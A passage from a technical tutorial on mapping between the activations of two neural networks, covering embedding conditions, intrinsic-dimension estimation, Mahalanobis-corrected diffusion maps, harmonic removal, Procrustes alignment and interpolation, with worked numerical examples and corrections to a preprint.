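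$$\alpha \le \frac{\|H(x)-H(y)\|^2}{\ell\,\|x-y\|^2} \le \beta \quad \text{for all } x \ne y \text{ in } \mathcal{M},$$

with $\alpha$ greater than zero. The closer $\alpha$ is to $\beta$, the more evenly the neurons reproduce the geometry of the inputs.

In the quadratic example, the ratio $\beta/\alpha$ depends heavily on the choice of $a$ and $b$. With $a = 0$ and $b = 0.5$, the best constants are $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\beta = 6.5$, a ratio of 26. With $a = 0$ and $b = 0.005$, the ratio is about 160,000. Both pairs embed the interval, but the functions in the second pair are nearly identical, and the formula for $x$ divides their difference by 0.01. If each activation is off by 0.001, the recovered $x$ can be off by 0.2, compared with 0.002 for the first pair. Activations recorded from a network contain little noise, but a fitted map has interpolation errors, and these are amplified in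 the same way.

Curvature also matters because the method of Bertalan and colleagues treats the network as linear on each small neighbourhood. Where the image of the manifold bends sharply, this approximation holds only for very small neighbourhoods, so the sample has to be denser. They report that the curvature varies widely with the choice of neurons, and they leave open which neurons to pick.

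Two simple precautions don't require knowing what the neurons do. The first is to record more than $2d+1$ neurons, as the definition allows. An extra neuron never reduces the distance between two lists of activations, and it can separate inputs that the other neurons leave too close together. The second is to draw many candidate sets of neurons at random, estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each set from pairs of sampled inputs, and keep a set with a small ratio.

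### ReLU neurons break the smoothness assumption

Whitney's theorem assumes smooth functions, and tanh is smooth. ReLU has a corner at zero, so the activations of a ReLU network are continuous but not smooth. These corners are a minor problem, because the theorem of Barański and colleagues requires only locally Lipschitz maps, which near each point stretch distances by at most a fixed factor, and ReLU networks satisfy this. Sauer's box-counting argument still works too, because it uses only the fact that small boxes have small images. We lose the guarantee that $T$ is smooth, since its slope can jump where a neuron switches on or off.

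The flat half of the ReLU function causes a more serious problem. On $[-1, 1]$, the neurons $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.3)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + 0.2)$ meet the theorem's requirement of three neurons, and none is constant or a copy of another. But all three are zero for every $x$ below $-0.2$, so they map 40% of the interval to a single point.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, which adds a random linear map that would tilt the flat part. Nobody adds such a map to a trained network, so ReLU neurons can fail with substantial probability. Suppose each of three neurons switches on at some point inside the interval and is equally likely, independently of the others, to be active to the right or to the left of that point. A quarter of the time, all three are active on the same side. They then all output zero near the other end of the interval, which collapses that end to a single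 point.

At least $d$ of the selected neurons must be active at every input, up to isolated points, because neurons that stay at zero add nothing to the rank. Recording more neurons makes this more likely. One can also record each neuron's weighted sum before ReLU sets negative values to zero. Bertalan and colleagues used ReLU in every layer of their image networks except the last, so the method doesn't depend on strict smoothness in practice.

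### Estimating the intrinsic dimension

All of these counts require a value for $d$. We know $d$ when we generate the inputs ourselves, as with the rotating horse, but for most data sets we have to estimate it. The usual estimators use the fact that the number of points within a small distance $r$ of a given point grows like $r^d$. Doubling the distance gives about twice as many points on a curve, four times as many on a surface and eight times as many in a solid.

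The simplest of them is TwoNN, short for "two nearest neighbours". For each point, find the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, and compute the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$. If the points are spread evenly at this scale, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere within distance $r_2$. The ratio exceeds a number $t$ when that neighbour lies within $r_2/t$, a region with a fraction $t^{-d}$ of the volume. So

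$$P(\mu > t) = t^{-d},$$

and the average of $\log \mu$ is $1/d$. Suppose five points have ratios of 1.2, 1.5, 1.1, 2.0 and 1.3. Their natural logarithms add up to about 1.64, so the estimate is $5/1.64$, or about 3. A real estimate uses thousands of points.

Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, give the more general formula, which compares the distance $r_k$ to the $k$-th neighbour with the distances to all closer ones:

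$$\frac{1}{\hat{d}} = \frac{1}{k-1}\left(\log\frac{r_k}{r_1} + \log\frac{r_k}{r_2} + \cdots + \log\frac{r_k}{r_{k-1}}\right).$$

Setting $k = 2$ gives TwoNN.

For language models, the estimates are small compared with the width of the layers. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) found values between 5 and 38 in models with hidden widths of 768 to 4,096, for which the theorem would require between 11 and 77 neurons. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) reports estimates of 1–3% of the layer width in six models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families. If these figures are right, a single layer has far more neurons than the theorem requires.

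Separate evidence suggests that activations follow curved, low-dimensional shapes. Goodfire collects examples in which language models represent days of the week and months of the year as loops, and years in history as a smooth curve. Each shape describes one concept, but $d$ has to count everything that varies in the inputs. If prompts vary in both month and year, for example, we would expect the activations to form at least a surface.

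The estimates for images are higher and change from layer to layer. Gafvert, Grindrod and colleagues (2024) applied TwoNN to 10,000 small colour photographs and their activations in a 104-layer image classifier in *On the hidden layer-to-layer topology of the representations of reality*.

| Layer | Width | Estimated $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 3,072 | 32.4 |
| First ReLU layer | 16,384 | 51.2 |
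| End of first stack | 65,536 | 93.5 |
| End of second stack | 32,768 | 67.0 |
| End of third stack | 16,384 | 44.9 |
| Average pooling | 256 | 16.2 |
| Fully connected | 10 | 8.1 |
| Class probabilities | 10 | 2.8 |

Schulte and Rügamer proved that the true dimension can't rise in a network made of Lipschitz layers, which include nearly all common types. If a layer stretches distances by at most a factor $L$, it sends all points within $r$ of an input to within $Lr$ of that input's image. The image therefore has at least as many points within $Lr$ as the input had within $r$, so the number of points can't fall with a larger exponent as the distance shrinks. Gafvert and colleagues explain the rise to 93.5 by repeated folding, which they compare to a curve that fills a surface, but such a curve can raise the dimension only because it stretches some distances without limit.

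So at least some of the estimates in the table are wrong, and the ratios $\mu$ may help explain why. The median of $\mu$ is $2^{1/d}$, which is 2 for a curve, 1.07 for $d = 10$ and 1.007 for $d = 100$. In high dimensions the estimator has to distinguish ratios that are all close to 1, and Schulte and Rügamer found that its estimates then fall far below the true value. They also found that in the early layers of language models the distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts. This pushes the ratios towards 1 and raises the estimate, even though the true dimension hasn't risen.

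These errors affect how many neurons to choose. If the estimated input dimension of 32.4 is accurate, 65 neurons are needed. However, researchers often treat such estimates as lower bounds. If 93.5 is a lower bound, the images must have a dimension of at least 93.5, and the count rises to 188. Noise can also push an estimate up, so neither count is certain, but using the larger one has little drawback in layers of more than 16,000 neurons. The final layer, with ten neurons, is too narrow under either estimate.

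### When d is large or not constant

A large $d$ is a problem mainly because of the number of inputs needed. Placing sample points 0.1 apart along every coordinate of a $d$-dimensional unit cube takes about $10^d$ points, which is 100 for a square and $10^{30}$ for $d = 30$, far more than any data set contains. Bertalan and colleagues list high-dimensional inputs among the method's open challenges. One way around this is to restrict the map to inputs that vary in only a few ways.

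The intrinsic dimension can also differ between parts of the data. Schulte and Rügamer cite evidence that images of different classes lie on separate manifolds with different dimensions. The theorem of Sauer and colleagues applies to a finite collection of these manifolds if we use the largest dimension, since the lower-dimensional ones need no more coordinates. In the rank test, we then have to expect a different rank on each manifold.

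Some data sets may not consist of manifolds. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tested the lists of numbers with which four language models represent tokens, the words and word fragments they take as input. The paper counted the tokens within each distance of a given token and plotted the count against distance on logarithmic scales, where the slope estimates the local dimension. In all four models, the slope around some tokens changed too abruptly for a smooth manifold of low curvature. These lists are the inputs to the first layer, so the result doesn't settle whether activations in later layers form manifolds.

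Later layers don't automatically repair such defects. Robinson and colleagues proved a version of the embedding theorem for typical transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Suppose an input has $w$ tokens, each described by up to $d$ coordinates, and we record $m$ output tokens of $\ell$ numbers each. The output preserves the shape of the input space, including its irregular points, when $m\ell > 2wd$ and $m \le w$. The first condition is the earlier requirement that the number of coordinates exceed twice the dimension.

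Strictly speaking, the intrinsic dimension of text is zero. Schulte and Rügamer note that a language model has a finite vocabulary, so a finite set of prompts gives a finite set of activations, and isolated points have dimension zero. The theorem would then require only one neuron, since a typical function takes a different value on each point. But the resulting map would be the lookup table again, which can't be used for new inputs. A useful $d$ for text has to describe how the activations spread out at some chosen scale.

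Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, show that the answer depends strongly on that scale. They used the GRIDE estimator, which compares the distances to the $k$-th and $(k/2)$-th neighbours, so a larger $k$ covers a larger neighbourhood. In Qwen3-8B, nouns appeared to have a higher dimension than prepositions, but the sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. When they matched the two groups at 25 words with 400 samples each, prepositions had the higher estimated dimension.

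This happens because activations for the same word in different contexts tend to cluster together. If each word has $m$ samples and $k$ is smaller than $m$, the neighbours can all belong to the same word, and the estimate measures how that word varies with context. Once $k/2$ reaches $m$, both neighbours must belong to other words, and the estimate measures how words differ from each other. With 10,000 samples and $k = 128$, the change begins at about 78 distinct words. An estimate of $d$ for choosing neurons should therefore come from the map-fitting set, at about the scale of the neighbourhoods used to build the map.

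## Building the map from neighbourhoods and diffusion maps

When the selected neurons embed the input manifold in both networks, an invertible map between their activations exists, but we still have to compute it from a finite sample. The difficulty is that each network stretches some parts of the manifold and compresses others. Bertalan and colleagues get round this by converting each network's activations into coordinates that depend only on the inputs, and joining the two networks there. Their map is

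$$T = \psi^{-1} \circ O \circ \varphi,$$

which we read from right to left. Here $\varphi$ converts network 1's activations into the new coordinates, and $O$ is an orthogonal map that lines these up with network 2's coordinates. The procedure that gives $\varphi$ for network 1 gives $\psi$ for network 2, so $\psi^{-1}$ converts coordinates into network 2's activations. The inverse of an orthogonal matrix is its transpose, so the map back is $T^{-1} = \varphi^{-1} \circ O^\top \circ \psi$.

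### Neighbourhoods and local covariances

Start by choosing $n$ inputs $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ that cover the manifold, and surround each with a neighbourhood of $q$ nearby inputs. Run all of them through the network and record the $\ell$ selected neurons. Write $y_i = H(x_i)$ for the activations at the centre of neighbourhood $i$, $y_i^{(1)}, \ldots, y_i^{(q)}$ for the activations of its $q$ inputs, and $\bar{y}_i$ for their mean. The local covariance is the $\ell \times \ell$ matrix

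$$C_i = \frac{1}{q-1}\sum_{j=1}^{q} \big(y_i^{(j)} - \bar{y}_i\big)\big(y_i^{(j)} - \bar{y}_i\big)^\top.$$

Over a small neighbourhood the network is nearly linear, so its Jacobian $J_i$ describes it well. This is the $\ell \times d$ matrix of the activations' derivatives with respect to $d$ coordinates on the manifold. If $\Sigma_i$ is the $d \times d$ covariance of the inputs in the neighbourhood, then

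$$C_i \approx J_i \Sigma_i J_i^\top.$$

The network maps a round cloud of inputs to an ellipsoid of activations, longest in the direction the network stretches most. Singer and Coifman (2008), in *Non-linear independent component analysis with diffusion maps*, used such ellipsoids to recover hidden variables from nonlinear measurements. They showed that if the inputs evenly fill a $d$-dimensional ball of radius $\delta$, their covariance is $\Sigma_i = \frac{\delta^2}{d+2} I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. For an interval ($d = 1$) with $\delta = 0.05$, the variance is about 0.0008.

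The radius $\delta$ has to be small enough for the linear approximation to hold. To test this, we can halve $\delta$ and check that $C_i/\delta^2$ stays nearly the same. Dsilva, Talmon and colleagues (2015), in *Data-Driven Reduction for Multiscale Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, apply a similar test to clouds from short simulations. They plot the size of the estimated covariance against the length of the simulation and look for a bend, beyond which the estimate is no longer reliable. They advise using the longest simulation that ends before the bend, because very short ones may produce too few samples.

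Automatic differentiation computes exact derivatives from the network's weights, so we can use $J_i J_i^\top$ in place of $C_i$ and don't need the cloud. Bertalan and colleagues did this for networks whose inputs come from a square, where the two input coordinates are also coordinates on the manifold. For images, the derivatives with respect to thousands of pixels include changes that never occur within the data set, so we first have to restrict the Jacobian to directions along the manifold. Otherwise, $J_i J_i^\top$ will usually have a rank above $d$.

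### Undoing each network's stretching

The next step is to measure distances between activations in a way that cancels the stretching. This requires inverting $C_i$, but $C_i$ has $\ell$ rows and a rank of only $d$, so it has no ordinary inverse. Singer and Coifman use a pseudo-inverse restricted to the $d$ largest eigenvalues $s_1, \ldots, s_d$ of $C_i$, with unit eigenvectors $v_1, \ldots, v_d$:

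$$C_i^\dagger = \sum_{m=1}^{d} \frac{1}{s_m} v_m v_m^\top.$$

The squared Mahalanobis distance between two points is then

$$D_{ij}^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(y_i - y_j)^\top \big(C_i^\dagger + C_j^\dagger\big)(y_i - y_j).$$

Suppose for a moment that the network is exactly linear, with Jacobian $J$, and that both neighbourhoods have input covariance $\Sigma$. Then $y_i - y_j = J(x_i - x_j)$, and

$$D_{ij}^2 = (x_i - x_j)^\top J^\top (J \Sigma J^\top)^\dagger J\,(x_i - x_j) = (x_i - x_j)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x_i - x_j).$$

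The Jacobian has cancelled, so the distance depends on the inputs and the shape of the clouds, but not on the network. A second network therefore gives the same distance, even if we record a different number of its neurons. *Nonlinear Intrinsic Variables and State Reconstruction in Multiscale Simulations* (2013) describes this property as invariance to the measurement function. Real networks are only approximately linear between neighbouring points, so the cancellation is approximate.

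The preprint's distance formula mistakenly has $(y_j - y_i)$ as its last factor instead of $(y_i - y_j)$, which makes every squared distance negative. Taken literally, the formula would make points look more similar the further apart they were. The preprint also leaves out the factor of ½, but this is harmless because it only doubles every squared distance.

To illustrate the correction, suppose neuron A computes $2x$ and neuron B computes $x + x^2$. Each is the only recorded neuron in its network, so with $\Sigma = 1$ the pseudo-inverse is one divided by the squared slope. The slope of A is always 2, and the slope of B is $1 + 2x$. At $x = 0.5$ and $x = 0.6$, A outputs 1.00 and 1.20, and B outputs 0.75 and 0.96. The raw squared gap for B is $0.21^2 = 0.0441$. Multiplying it by the sum of the inverse squared slopes, $1/2^2 + 1/2.2^2 = 0.4566$, gives $0.0201$.

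| Inputs | Neuron | Raw squared gap | Sum of inverse squared slopes | Corrected squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.6 | A | 0.0400 | 0.5000 | 0.0200 |
| 0.5 and 0.6 | B | 0.0441 | 0.4566 | 0.0201 |
| 0 and 0.1 | A | 0.0400 | 0.5000 | 0.0200 |
| 0 and 0.1 | B | 0.0121 | 1.6944 | 0.0205 |

The corrected gaps leave out the factor of ½, so they should all equal twice the squared input distance, which is 0.02. The raw gaps for B differ by a factor of more than three between the two pairs, while the corrected gaps differ by about 2%.

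Averaging the estimates from the slopes at both ends is more accurate than using either slope alone. For B between 0.5 and 0.6, the slope at 0.5 gives a squared input distance of 0.0110 and the slope at 0.6 gives 0.0091. Their average is 0.0101, and the true value is 0.0100. Singer and Coifman compare this to the trapezoidal rule in numerical integration. The leading errors at the two ends cancel, so the remaining error shrinks with the fourth power of the distance. They warn that using only one end also adds a term to the later calculation that depends on the particular measurement function. For two networks, this term would spoil the match between their coordinates.

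Now suppose that both neurons belong to the same network. At $x = 0.5$ both have slope 2, so

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 4 \\ 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^\dagger = \begin{pmatrix} 1/16 & 1/16 \\ 1/16 & 1/16 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This $C$ has eigenvalues 8 and 0, so it has no ordinary inverse, although the algorithm listed in the preprint requires one. Bertalan and colleagues say they used a pseudo-inverse for the horse images. Averaging the results from the two ends again gives a squared input distance of 0.0100.

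If we estimate $C$ from a cloud, the zero eigenvalue becomes small but positive, because neuron B's response is slightly curved. For inputs spread evenly within 0.05 of $x = 0.5$, the eigenvalues are about $7 \times 10^{-3}$ and $3 \times 10^{-7}$. Inverting both would make the squared distance to $x = 0.6$ about 15 times too large, with nearly all of it coming from the smaller eigenvalue. By default, many pseudo-inverse routines discard only eigenvalues close to rounding error, so we have to set the rank to $d$ explicitly. If we set it too low, inputs that differ only in the discarded direction appear to coincide.

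### Giving both networks consistent neighbourhoods

Because $\Sigma$ remains in the formula, corresponding neighbourhoods must have the same shape in both networks, though they needn't be round. If both networks receive the same cloud of inputs, any lopsidedness affects both sets of distances equally. Sharing inputs also makes small clouds usable. The variance of eleven normally distributed inputs typically differs from the true variance by about 45%, compared with 4% for 1,024 inputs, but a shared error does little harm to the match between the networks. If we draw separate clouds for each network, the errors differ and the distances no longer match. We can detect this by redrawing the clouds for one network and measuring how much its distances change.

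Consistent neighbourhoods are harder to obtain when the two networks take different inputs. In the example with the stretched line, Bertalan and colleagues drew each neighbourhood in the domain of network 1 and applied the stretching rule $S$ to get the neighbourhood for network 2. Differentiating each network with respect to its own inputs wouldn't work here. It would recover distances in each network's own domain, and these differ because $S$ stretches the line unevenly. We don't need to know $S$ if some shared process generates the neighbourhoods. For example, if two cameras film the same turning horse, the frames just before and after a given moment cover the same range of angles for both. The preprint lists obtaining such neighbourhoods as an open challenge and suggests that researchers record neighbourhood information when they collect data.

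### From distances to coordinates

The Mahalanobis distance is accurate only for nearby points. For neuron B, the squared distance between $x = 0.5$ and $x = 1.5$ comes out as 1.41 instead of 1. A diffusion map suits this situation because it builds coordinates for the whole data set from short distances alone. It begins with a Gaussian kernel, which converts each distance into a similarity between 0 and 1:

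$$K_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{D_{ij}^2}{2\varepsilon}\right).$$

The kernel's width is $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Two points three widths apart have a similarity of only 0.01, so their distance hardly affects the result.

Next come two normalisations. Let $P_{ii} = \sum_j K_{ij}$, which is large where the sample is crowded, and compute

$$W_{ij} = \frac{K_{ij}}{P_{ii} P_{jj}}, \qquad Q_{ii} = \sum_j W_{ij}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{W_{ij}}{Q_{ii}}.$$

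Dividing by $P$ stops crowded regions from counting more just because they contain more points. Dividing by $Q$ makes each row of $A$ sum to one, so multiplying a list of values by $A$ replaces each value with a weighted average of the values at nearby points.

The coordinates are eigenvectors of $A$, which are lists of values that this averaging only multiplies by a constant. To compute them, Bertalan and colleagues use the symmetric matrix $Q^{-1/2} W Q^{-1/2}$, which has the same eigenvalues $1 = a_0 \ge a_1 \ge \ldots$ and is easier to handle numerically. Each eigenvector $v_p$ of this matrix gives an eigenvector $\varphi_p = Q^{-1/2} v_p$ of $A$. The entry $\varphi_p(i)$ is the $p$-th coordinate of point $i$.

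A line segment of length $L$ shows what these eigenvectors look like. Averaging a smooth function $f$ with a narrow Gaussian of variance $\varepsilon$ gives approximately $f + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} f''$. An eigenvector must therefore satisfy $f'' = -\mu f$ for some number $\mu$, and it must be flat at the two ends. The solutions are

$$f(x) = \cos\left(\frac{k \pi x}{L}\right), \qquad \mu_k = \left(\frac{k\pi}{L}\right)^2, \qquad a_k \approx e^{-\varepsilon \mu_k / 2},$$

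for $k = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$. The case $k = 0$ is a constant, which carries no information about position. The case $k = 1$ falls steadily from one end of the segment to the other, so its value determines $x$.

### Why the two sets of coordinates agree

If both networks receive the same inputs, the corrected distances agree, so the two kernel matrices are equal, and so are the matrices $A$. Their eigenvectors can then differ only in sign or, where several eigenvectors share an eigenvalue, by an orthogonal transformation among them.

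When the two samples contain different inputs, we can't compare the matrices entry by entry, so we need to use a property of the manifold itself. On a curved manifold, the second derivative in the averaging formula becomes the *Laplace–Beltrami operator*, written $\Delta$, which is the sum of a function's second derivatives in $d$ perpendicular directions along the manifold. This operator depends only on distances within the manifold. The corrected distances make each network's map from inputs to activations an isometry, so both sets of activations have the same operator, with the same eigenvalues.

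Suppose that $f_1, \ldots, f_r$ are the first network's eigenfunctions for one eigenvalue, and $g_1, \ldots, g_r$ are the second network's for the same eigenvalue. Each function is scaled to have mean square one, and the functions within each list are chosen to be uncorrelated. Both lists are then orthonormal bases for the same space of functions, so an orthogonal matrix converts one into the other. Collecting these matrices for all the eigenvalues gives $O$. When $r = 1$, the matrix is a single number, $1$ or $-1$.

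*Local Kernels and the Geometric Structure of Data* (Berry and Sauer, 2014) uses the same argument to reconstruct a diffeomorphism between two data sets. Berry and Sauer tested it on 10,000 points from a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut) and the same points after uneven stretching. With ordinary distances, no linear map could align the first ten eigenvectors of the two sets. After they corrected the distances on the stretched torus, a linear map aligned them closely. Their correction estimates the stretching by comparing each point's neighbours with those neighbours' partners in the other set, so every point needs a partner. Bertalan and colleagues instead correct each network separately and need only a few known pairs to find $O$.

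Singer and Coifman tested whether the corrected distances recover the original geometry. They took 2,000 points in a square, used cubic functions to distort it into a mushroom shape, and estimated the local covariances from 200 short simulations per point. The eigenvalues of the Laplace–Beltrami operator on a unit square are $\pi^2$ times 0, 1, 1, 2, 4, 4, 5, 5, 8 and so on, and this sequence was easy to recognise in their results. Two of the computed eigenvectors each followed one of the original coordinates, whereas ordinary diffusion maps of the mushroom gave eigenvectors that mixed the two coordinates nonlinearly.

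We can therefore test the two networks before any alignment by computing $\mu_p = -\frac{2}{\varepsilon} \log a_p$ for each and comparing the two lists, which should be nearly the same. This requires no known pairs. If the lists disagree, the cause must be the distances, the sampling or the kernel width, and no choice of $O$ will fix it.

The division by $P$ matters most when the two networks' samples differ. Without it, as in the original version by Singer and Coifman, the limiting operator has an extra term that depends on the sampling density. This term is the same for both networks if they share the same inputs, so the coordinates still match, but the eigenvalues and eigenvectors will differ if the samples are concentrated in different places. Berry and Sauer proved that the division removes the effect of any smooth density in the limit of many points. It can't fill in regions that have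 no samples. Bertalan and colleagues list widely varying density as an open problem, and suggest that local conformal autoencoders, which are neural networks trained on similar neighbourhoods, may help.

### Choosing the kernel width

The kernel has to be narrow enough that the distances within it are accurate, but wide enough that each point has several neighbours. *Enabling Probabilistic Learning on Manifolds through Double Diffusion Maps* (2025) notes that small values of $\varepsilon$ emphasise fine local structure, while large ones smooth the geometry. If the kernel is much too narrow, the sample breaks into disconnected clusters, and the leading eigenvectors are constant on each cluster and jump between them. If it is much too wide, nearly all similarities are close to 1, and every eigenvalue after the first drops towards zero.

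A moderately wide kernel is more dangerous because the eigenvectors still look smooth. Dsilva and colleagues demonstrate this with a slow variable $x_1$ and a rapidly fluctuating variable $x_2$, which they measure only through $x_1 + x_2^2$ and $x_2$. The corrected squared distance between two points is too large by exactly the fourth power of their gap in $x_2$. The first non-constant eigenvector follows $x_1$ closely at a suitable kernel width, but not when the kernel is wide enough for these errors to dominate. To find the safe range of widths without knowing the true variables, they plot the corrected squared distance against the raw distance and look for the point where it stops growing quadratically.

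Researchers use several automatic rules, which can give very different widths. Bertalan and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to the median squared distance from a point to its tenth-nearest neighbour. In their experiments on the torus, Berry and Sauer used the mean squared distance to the nearest neighbour. *Parsimonious Representation of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems Through Manifold Learning* (Dsilva, Talmon and colleagues, 2015) often uses the median distance between all pairs of points as the width. For 512 evenly spaced points between $-1$ and 1, these rules give widths of about 0.02, 0.004 and 0.6. The largest is risky here because it includes many pairs for which the correction is inaccurate.

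The automatic rule also provides a check on the distances: if they agree between two networks given the same inputs, the rule must give the same $\varepsilon$ for both. In the parabola experiment, Bertalan and colleagues report $\varepsilon$ values of 13.3 for the network with one recorded neuron and 55.4 for the network with eight, so the two sets of distances were on different scales, even though the map worked. Inverting tiny eigenvalues in the eight-neuron network would cause a difference in this direction, though other explanations are possible. If the distances differed only by a constant factor, the mismatch would be harmless, because $\varepsilon$ grows with that factor and the kernel stays the same.

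### Dropping harmonics

On the line segment, the eigenvector $\cos(2\pi x/L)$ is a *harmonic* of the earlier eigenvector $\cos(\pi x/L)$. It is a function of the earlier one, because $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$, so including it won't distinguish any inputs that the earlier one merges.

Harmonics can also push useful eigenvectors down the list. A rectangular strip of length 3.5 and width 1 has eigenvalues $\mu = \pi^2(k_1^2/3.5^2 + k_2^2)$, where $k_1$ and $k_2$ count the half-waves along and across it. The smallest nonzero ones are $\pi^2$ times 0.08, 0.33, 0.73 and 1. The eigenvectors for the first three all describe position along the strip, and only the fourth describes position across it. Keeping only the first two or three would collapse the strip to a curve. *Learning the Latent dynamics of Fluid flows from High-Fidelity Numerical Simulations* (2024) points out that the common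 rule of keeping all eigenvectors up to a large gap in the eigenvalues can fail because some of the leading eigenvectors may be harmonics.

Dsilva and colleagues detect harmonics by trying to predict each eigenvector from the earlier ones. For each point $i$, they fit a linear function to the other points, with more weight on those whose earlier coordinates are close to those of point $i$, and use it to predict $\varphi_k(i)$. Writing $\hat{\varphi}_k(i)$ for the prediction, they compute the relative error

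$$r_k = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i \big(\varphi_k(i) - \hat{\varphi}_k(i)\big)^2}{\sum_i \varphi_k(i)^2}}.$$

If $r_k$ is close to zero, $\varphi_k$ is a harmonic and we can drop it, but if $r_k$ is large, $\varphi_k$ describes a new direction. The first non-constant eigenvector has no predecessors, so they set $r_1 = 1$. The weights come from a Gaussian whose width is one third of the median distance between points in the earlier coordinates, which they found works well in practice.

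The number of eigenvectors that remain depends on the manifold. A line segment needs one and a rectangle needs two. A closed loop also needs two, $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, just as it needs more than one neuron. The test correctly keeps both, since $\sin\theta$ isn't a function of $\cos\theta$. The preprint says to keep as many eigenvectors as there are recorded neurons, which is at least $2d+1$. That can't be followed literally once the harmonics are removed, because a line segment then has only one non-constant eigenvector left.

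With too few eigenvectors, inputs that are far apart receive nearly the same coordinates, and the reconstructed activations will be wrong for at least some of them. Using too many adds coordinates that no orthogonal map can align, because later eigenvectors oscillate faster and a finite sample represents them less accurately.

We also shouldn't cut the list of eigenvectors in the middle of a group that shares an eigenvalue. On a square, $\cos \pi x_1$ and $\cos \pi x_2$ have the same eigenvalue. If we keep only one eigenvector per network, network 1 might give $\cos \pi x_1$ and network 2 might give $(\cos \pi x_1 + \cos \pi x_2)/\sqrt{2}$, and multiplying by $1$ or $-1$ can't convert one into the other. If we keep both eigenvectors from each network, a rotation or reflection can convert one network's pair into the other's.

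### Aligning the coordinates

An orthogonal map can't change scale, so we first have to put both sets of coordinates on the same scale. We can do this by dividing every eigenvector by the constant eigenvector $\varphi_0$, which gives coordinates with a mean square of one if we weight each point $i$ by $Q_{ii}$. On a line segment, the first coordinate then becomes $\pm\sqrt{2}\cos(\pi x/L)$, whatever the number of points or the kernel width.

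After that, we should leave out the constant eigenvector $\varphi_0$. When Stroescu (2022) aligned all the eigenvectors together in *Constructing Transformations Between Pre-trained Neural Networks*, a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, the fitted matrix mixed the constant one with the others, so it was no longer constant after the transformation. Stroescu fixed this by aligning only the remaining eigenvectors and converting one constant into the other by multiplying it by their ratio. Leaving the constant out of the coordinates would work equally well, since it is the same for every input.

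Now take $N$ inputs whose partners we know, and write $u_k$ and $w_k$ for the coordinates of pair $k$ in networks 1 and 2. The orthogonal Procrustes method finds the orthogonal matrix that minimises

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N} \| O u_k - w_k \|^2.$$

The method computes $O$ in one step. It factorises $\sum_k w_k u_k^\top$ by singular value decomposition as $U S V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal and $S$ is diagonal with no negative entries, and then sets $O = U V^\top$.

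The preprint also mistakenly has $O \in SO(\ell)$, where $SO(\ell)$ is the set of pure rotations. The right set is $O(\ell)$, which also contains reflections. In one dimension the only rotation is multiplication by 1, but the preprint's one-dimensional examples allow multiplication by $-1$. The difference matters in practice because some Procrustes routines, designed for rigid objects such as molecules, allow only rotations. If the true map is a reflection, such a routine leaves a large misfit that doesn't shrink as we add pairs.

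For example, let network 1 have neuron A, network 2 have neuron B, and the inputs run from 0 to 1. An activation of 1.2 in network 1 comes from $x = 0.6$, and its coordinate is $\sqrt{2}\cos(0.6\pi) = -0.437$. Suppose the eigenvector for network 2 has the opposite sign, so $O = -1$ and the aligned coordinate is 0.437. The point in network 2 with this coordinate has activation $0.6 + 0.6^2 = 0.96$, so $T(1.2) = 0.96$, which is correct.

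With the wrong sign, the result would be 0.56, which is the activation for $x = 0.4$. The map would then pair each input $x$ with $1 - x$. It would still be smooth and invertible, so we can detect the mistake only by checking known pairs. A pair near the middle of the interval doesn't help, because its coordinate is close to zero with either sign. Bertalan and colleagues used two pairs to determine the sign for the horse images. With $r$ coordinates, we need at least $r$ pairs that point in different directions, and a few more to test the result.

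If no pairs are available, the preprint suggests the iterative closest point algorithm. It matches each point in one set with the nearest point in the other, computes $O$ from these provisional pairs, and repeats until the matches stop changing. The result depends on the starting position, and it is a warning sign if different starts lead to different maps. The algorithm also can't distinguish between symmetric solutions. A segment looks the same from either end, a square has eight symmetries and a circle has infinitely many, so the wrong alignment can fit as well as the right one. Some known pairs are needed to find the right alignment for these shapes.

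### Interpolating in both directions

$\varphi$ and $\psi$ have values only at the sampled points, so using the map on new activations requires two interpolations, first from network 1's activations to its coordinates and then from the aligned coordinates to network 2's activations. Nearest-neighbour interpolation, the preprint's default, copies the value of the closest sample. It is easy to use, but all activations closest to the same sample give the same result, so the output changes in steps and the interpolated map isn't strictly invertible between samples.

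The Nyström method extends the eigenvectors with the same averaging that defined them:

$$\varphi_p(y) = \frac{1}{a_p} \sum_{j} A(y, y_j)\, \varphi_p(j),$$

where $A(y, y_j)$ is the normalised similarity between the new point $y$ and sample $j$. The Mahalanobis distance uses the local covariance at both ends, so each new point needs its own neighbourhood. The method also divides by the eigenvalue, so if $a_p = 0.05$, it multiplies any error in the average by 20. Coordinates that are accurate for low $p$ but erratic for high $p$ suggest this problem. It also works only towards the coordinates, and we need another method for the way back.

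Radial-basis interpolation adds up functions centred on the samples, such as smooth bumps, with weights chosen so that the sum passes through the known values. It works in both directions and needs no neighbourhood at new points. Stroescu had planned to use Nyström for the first step and another kernel method, geometric harmonics, for the way back, but radial-basis interpolation did better over repeated runs. If the data are noisy, it can oscillate between samples, and the error is then tiny on the samples but much larger on held-out inputs. A smoothing parameter reduces the oscillation, though Stroescu got the best results without smoothing.

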